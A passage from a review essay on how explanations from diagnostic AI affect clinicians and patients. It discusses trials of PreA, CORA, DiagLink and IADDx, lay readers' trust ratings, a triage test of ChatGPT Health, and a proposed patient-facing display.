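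This looks like anchoring, though a physician working alone might have arrived at the same list, because the patient could not name the drug. Zhou and colleagues consider the outcome acceptable because the physician had the right type of disease and DiagLink recommended tests that would have revealed the cause. That is reasonable as far as the patient's safety is concerned, but it doesn't show whether the physician would have thought of the antibiotic without DiagLink's list. A better test would include many cases with a wrong diagnosis at the top of the list and compare how often physicians repeat it when they see it early or late.

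### Reports in real consultations

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real patients at two busy hospitals in western China, whereas the experiments above all used written cases, images or actors. The chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with their medical history, suggested tests and treatment, and one to three possible diagnoses, each with evidence for and against it. A third of the patients used PreA alone, a third used it with help from staff and a third did not use it. The analysis included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

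Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists rated PreA's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the other patients' reports, which contained only age and sex. Because the trial compared a detailed report with almost no information, it does not show how much of the benefit, if any, came from the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

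The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each PreA report. In that time, a doctor can pick up the main complaint and the suggested diagnoses, but can hardly check the evidence for each disease against the patient's history. The specialist could check some of that evidence by talking to the patient. Still, experiments that let participants study an explanation for as long as they like may overestimate how closely specialists in hospitals like these will examine it.

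Tao and colleagues examined whether the specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. A classifier could hardly tell the notes about PreA's patients from the notes about the others, which they call "compelling evidence" against direct adoption. This result does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the researchers had already tried to prevent copying by having the specialists read the reports on the patient's phone. A specialist who accepted PreA's diagnosis and wrote it down in their usual style would also have produced an ordinary-looking note.

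The diagnoses in PreA's reports essentially agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. So when specialists wrote down a diagnosis, it matched PreA's more than nine times out of ten. PreA may have been very accurate, or the specialists may have deferred to it. Finding out which would require an independent judgement of what each patient had, and the trial did not follow patients to establish this. The trial provides good evidence that such reports save time in crowded hospitals and that specialists like them, but it did not measure whether anyone caught PreA's errors.

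### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the tasks did. An explanation can raise accuracy only if clinicians make mistakes that it could prevent. Clinicians working alone were right 66% to 73% of the time in the experiments on respiratory failure, melanoma and dermatology questions, so they had plenty of room to improve. But the doctors in Chu and colleagues' experiment were right about 96% of the time whichever format they saw.

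Explanations also differ in how much new information they give a clinician. A marked region on an X-ray adds little to what a trained reader can see. Chu and colleagues' four formats arranged the same information in different ways, so it is unsurprising that they affected speed more than accuracy. CORA's passages could give a physician new information, such as the recommended treatment for a disease they rarely see. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations could supply a connection the radiologist had missed between a symptom and a finding in the image. In both cases the text may have helped by supplying medical knowledge, even if it was unfaithful.

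*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. In several of them, explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts were associated with better objective results and better ratings. Explanations that highlighted parts of an image more often improved clinicians' impressions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. This fits the idea that explanations help when they add information, although the melanoma system also named concepts and did not significantly improve accuracy. The reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile.

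The AI's error rate also differed between the experiments. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot study in which the AI's advice was always correct, so any explanation that persuaded participants to follow it would have improved their accuracy. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have a different effect. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the AI predictions came from a biased model.

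CORA was wrong about roughly one question in eight, and the physicians' corrections far outnumbered their new mistakes. If it had been wrong about half of the questions and the physicians had reacted to right and wrong answers at the same rates, corrections and new mistakes would have been roughly equal in number. Physicians would probably notice such a poor system and stop relying on it, but poor performance on one rare disease would be harder to notice in a system that generally does well.

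The headline figures depend most on the comparison group. Comparing explained AI advice with no AI measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation, so the explanation can appear to help even if all of the benefit comes from the advice. The table separates the two effects where the experiments allow it.

| Experiment | Advice with explanation, compared with no AI | Advice with explanation, compared with advice alone |
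|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | +4.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | −9.1 points | +2.3 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues, differential | +2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step by step | +12.2 points | +7.2 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | +11.8 points | Not tested |

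If the melanoma researchers had left out the phase that showed only the AI's diagnosis, they would have reported a seven-point gain from explainable AI, and readers might have credited all of it to the explanations. CORA's 11.8-point gain could also come partly from the diagnosis itself. The only clear benefit in the right-hand column is the 7.2 points for step-by-step explanations, but the radiologists who saw those explanations also received slightly better advice.

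Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment on citations that would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would give physicians both right and wrong answers and pair each kind with passages that support it, passages that only concern the same topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. A wrong answer can't have truly supporting evidence, so one combination is impossible, but the others would show whether physicians respond to what the passages contain or only to their presence. The same design would work for diagnosis paths, with links that apply to the patient, links that are true but irrelevant, and no path.

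## What patients are shown and what they gain

Developers disagree about whether patients should see a chatbot's candidate diseases. Xu and colleagues argue that patients, like clinicians, find it hard to accept a reply without a clear diagnostic basis. They therefore present IADDx's candidate list and diagnosis path as useful to both groups. Zhou and colleagues designed DiagLink to hide all candidate diseases from the patient. In that system, a physician decides on the diagnosis and when to share it.

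### The case for showing the list and the case for hiding it

IADDx's reply to the patient with upper abdominal pain named one disease and recommended three medicines. Before agreeing to take them, the patient might reasonably want to know what else could cause the pain and which possibilities the chatbot had considered. Without this information, their consent to treatment would mean little. A list of the possibilities could also help the patient understand the illness, and seeing the diagnosis path would let them object that they had noticed no acid reflux.

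But the same list could do harm. A patient whose tight chest came from the heart might be reassured by seeing four digestive diseases, then stay at home and take an antacid. If the pain happened to ease, the patient might take this as proof of reflux. A list that gave heart disease a 5% probability might frighten people, although 19 out of 20 patients with that result would not have it.

Neither side has tested its position on patients. Xu and colleagues illustrate theirs with a single dialogue, and none of the three systems that Zhou and colleagues compared showed patients a list of candidates.

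The two designs also suit different situations. DiagLink can withhold its list of candidate diseases because a physician is about to take over, but many people consult a chatbot before they have decided to see anyone. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients on the urgency of care, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot that hides the list from these people still has to tell them how urgently they need care.

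Patients saw such lists before language models became common. Ada, a symptom-checker app, asks questions and returns a ranked list of possible diseases with advice on where to seek care. Zhou and colleagues cite an evaluation on data from US emergency patients in which Ada's top three suggestions included the right disease about 63% of the time and its advice on urgency was unsafe in 14% of cases.

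### A record that patients can correct

DiagLink shows patients what it has recorded about them in a panel beside the chat, which fills with a structured history as they answer questions. The patient reviews and amends this history before it goes to the physician, who can also open the full conversation. Once the physician has confirmed a diagnosis and a plan, DiagLink rewrites them in plain language, and the physician reviews the text before the patient receives it.

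In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 12 volunteers played patients and each rated one consultation through DiagLink and one through a plain text chat with a physician. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for "I was helped to understand my condition and the related information" was 4.58 for DiagLink and 3.83 for the text chat.

Zhou and colleagues write that the structured history gives patients more transparency and a stronger sense of control. That may be true, but the panel was one of several differences. DiagLink also guided the conversation with one or two questions at a time, used a supportive tone, and reworded the physician's reply. Ratings rose on all ten questionnaire items, and seven rose by more than the rating for understanding. The largest rise, from 2.33 to 4.58, was for feeling relaxed and at ease, which a list of symptoms can hardly explain. The volunteers may simply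 have preferred DiagLink and rated it higher on every item.

They were also rating their understanding of an illness they did not have, and nobody checked what they had understood. A better test would give people the same chatbot with and without the panel, plant a few errors in the record, and count how many they correct.

Such a panel could be useful because people often leave out important information. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations such as a sudden, severe headache. Three groups used a language model, while a control group relied on whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

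The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final list | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models did much worse in conversation than when they received the whole case, partly because participants did not tell them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. A record with visible blanks, such as "name of the medicine: unknown", might prompt people to fill them in, although they did not test one.

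### Choosing between diseases

The gap between the last two rows of the table matters more for the dispute over showing patients a differential. The models' replies included a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but only about a third of the participants' final lists contained one, which means many participants were shown a relevant condition and did not list it.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of the entries were correct. If participants had picked suggestions at random, about 34% of their choices would have been correct, so their judgement added less than five percentage points. The comparison is approximate because participants could also list conditions that the model had not mentioned, but it is the most direct evidence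 here that most patients cannot tell which disease on a list fits them.

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people with a language model. All groups chose the right level of care about equally often, in around 43% of answers, and tended to underestimate the urgency. The models date from 2024. Current ones would probably make fewer wrong suggestions, but they would not make users better at recognising the wrong ones that remain. A few participants did notice a model's mistake and steer the conversation away from it.

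Afolabi and colleagues, who also ran the ablation and hint tests on exam questions, compared how physicians and lay readers judge a chatbot's answers. They had three models each answer 30 questions from AskDocs, an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay readers rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them.

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay readers) | Ease of understanding (lay readers) | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
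|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 3.83 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 4.03 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 4.20 | 0.47 |

Lay readers ranked the models for trust in the same order as physicians ranked them for accuracy, but they hardly distinguished between them. Their average trust scores differed by at most 0.15 points, compared with up to 0.54 points for the physicians' accuracy scores.

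The last column shows whether lay readers put more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate. Trust rose somewhat with rated accuracy for Gemini's answers and hardly at all for the other two models'. For GPT-5, lay trust rose with the physicians' rating for logical consistency (a correlation of 0.50). This would fit the worry that readers respond to whether an answer is logically consistent and not to whether it is true, but Claude's answers showed no such pattern.

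Noise in the ratings accounts for part of this. The average ratings had a reliability of only about 0.5 in both groups, so even if the underlying judgments of physicians and lay readers had agreed fully, the correlation would have been about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.49. Gemini's 0.47 is close to that expected maximum. The values for GPT-5 and Claude are well below it, but each is based on only 30 answers, and the true correlation for GPT-5 could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.3 and 0.4.

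The physicians also considered most of the answers fairly safe, so the lay readers had few dangerous ones to recognise. These readers were young (about 25 on average), most had a degree or were studying for one, and they were reading about other people's symptoms. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that lay people trust accurate answers more than inaccurate ones, but it does not measure how often patients would believe seriously wrong advice.

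It also suggests that more complete answers can be harder for lay readers to understand. GPT-5's answers were the most complete and the hardest to understand. Among them, those that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder than the rest. Adding a differential diagnosis and a diagnosis path could make replies even harder to understand.

### A graph that changes with every answer

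Unlike DiagLink, the system in *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the user every step. It is designed for traditional Chinese medicine, which sorts illnesses into syndromes, or patterns of symptoms, according to its own theory. Its intended users include patients assessing themselves as well as practitioners and students.

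The patient describes symptoms in a chat, and the system highlights the ones it recognises and asks the patient to confirm or deny them. It then draws a graph with the confirmed symptoms in red and the candidate syndromes in green. It picks follow-up questions mainly by their information gain and redraws the graph after each answer, so the patient can watch the candidates narrow and see what each answer changed. This is useful because a patient who sees the graph change unexpectedly has a reason to check whether the system misinterpreted the answer.

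The evaluation tested this with language models rather than people. Gemini 3 Flash played the patient in 30 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each consultation from the patient's point of view, with and without the graph. With the graph, the average rating for trust rose from 2.10 to 2.70 out of 5, and the average over all five questions rose from 2.22 to 2.97. The effect is large in statistical terms because the ratings varied little, but even with the graph, both averages were below the middle of the scale.

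Wang and colleagues did not report trust separately for right and wrong diagnoses. In another test, on more than 2,000 clinical records, the system's first choice matched the recorded syndrome in 47% of cases, compared with 20% for DeepSeek R1, a general language model. If the system was about as accurate in the trust test, and showing the graph raised trust equally in every case, the graph would have raised trust in wrong diagnoses more often than in right ones.

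The same judge also rated treatment plans with and without references. References raised the overall score for the quality of the evidence from 2.95 to 4.21, but the score for how well the plans supported comprehension stayed about the same (4.66 without references and 4.61 with them). If patients reacted the same way, references would make them more likely to believe a plan but wouldn't help them understand it.

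But a language model may be a poor substitute for a patient. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the chatbots scored better, and the results were only weakly related to those from the real conversations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a controlled study with users.

### When an explanation names a danger and the advice ignores it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it that month on 60 short cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. Each answer had to include a short explanation and one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

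In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough. *CARE-Bench* cites this as evidence of poor calibration, but the figure comes from only two clinical scenarios. The tool underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin) in 5 of 32. It made no such mistake in 128 answers about a separate set of textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery).

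The ketoacidosis case matters most for deciding what to show patients. A thirsty, slightly nauseated 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes had blood results that met the criteria for ketoacidosis. One explanation described the pattern as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", but the recommendation was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Others also named the disease, but listed the patient's alertness, ability to sip fluids, or normal kidney values as reassuring. In Mount Sinai's news release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, Ramaswamy describes a similar asthma answer, in which the explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure but the advice was still to wait.

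A physician who read "ketoacidosis" next to "within 24 to 48 hours" would see the contradiction at once. Some patients with type 1 diabetes would too, because they have learned to watch for ketoacidosis. Most other people would probably notice the calm tone and reassuring details instead. Only readers who already knew how urgent ketoacidosis is could catch the error from the explanation.

Developers could automate this check instead of leaving it to the patient. A simple program could store a minimum urgency for each dangerous disease and block any reply that names the disease as likely but recommends slower care. This would catch the ketoacidosis answers, but not an explanation that never mentions the danger.

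ChatGPT Health was also often too cautious, so mentioning more dangerous diseases would not solve the problem. In 83 of 128 answers about people who could safely stay at home (65%), it told them to see a doctor or go to the emergency department. The share was 34% when the case included test results and measurements such as blood pressure, and 95% when it described only symptoms and history, which is all that most people at home can provide. *CARE-Bench* points out that unnecessary urgent-care advice adds to the demand on emergency departments, where crowding delays care for others.

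The tool had to choose one recommendation without asking for more information, which it might normally have done. The results are also from the version available in January 2026, and later versions may do better.

### A display for the patient with upper abdominal pain

Patients can correct a record, but they are poor at choosing between diseases and may miss a danger that an explanation mentions in passing. A sensible display would therefore start with what to do, then show what the chatbot has recorded, and leave the full differential for those who ask for it. For the patient in the running example, it might read:

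- Have a doctor examine you today, including your heart. Call an ambulance if your chest feels tight again, or if you become breathless or start to sweat.
- Acid reflux could explain your symptoms, but a heart problem can feel similar, and a chat cannot rule it out.
- You reported pain in the upper abdomen for a week, sometimes reaching the back, a tight chest last night, and a slight burning since yesterday that eased after medicine. You have not noticed acid reflux.
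- Still unknown: your age, the name of the medicine, and any earlier heart trouble.
- Does your chest feel tight when you climb stairs? If so, a heart problem is more likely.

The patient should be able to edit the recorded symptoms and fill in the unknown items, and the chatbot should then work out its advice again.

The second line gives the suspected disease and the most important alternative, which is the minimum the patient needs for consent. Adding IADDx's four reflux conditions would help little, since a patient could hardly tell them apart and the distinction would not change what to do tonight. Showing the diagnosis path would be worse, because it includes acid reflux by mistake. The patient should still be able to open the full list, because some people will want it and none of these studies shows that hiding it protects them. The physician who examines the patient should see the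 full list from the start.

The evidence supports some parts of this display better than others. Bean and colleagues show that people leave out symptoms and misjudge lists of diseases, but nobody has shown that seeing blanks in a record leads people to disclose more, or that giving a reason for a question improves the answer. To find out, researchers could randomly give people a plain reply, this display, or this display with the full list open, and make the chatbot's advice wrong in some cases. They should then count how many people seek urgent care when the chatbot wrongly tells them to wait, and how many do so when they could safely have stayed at home.
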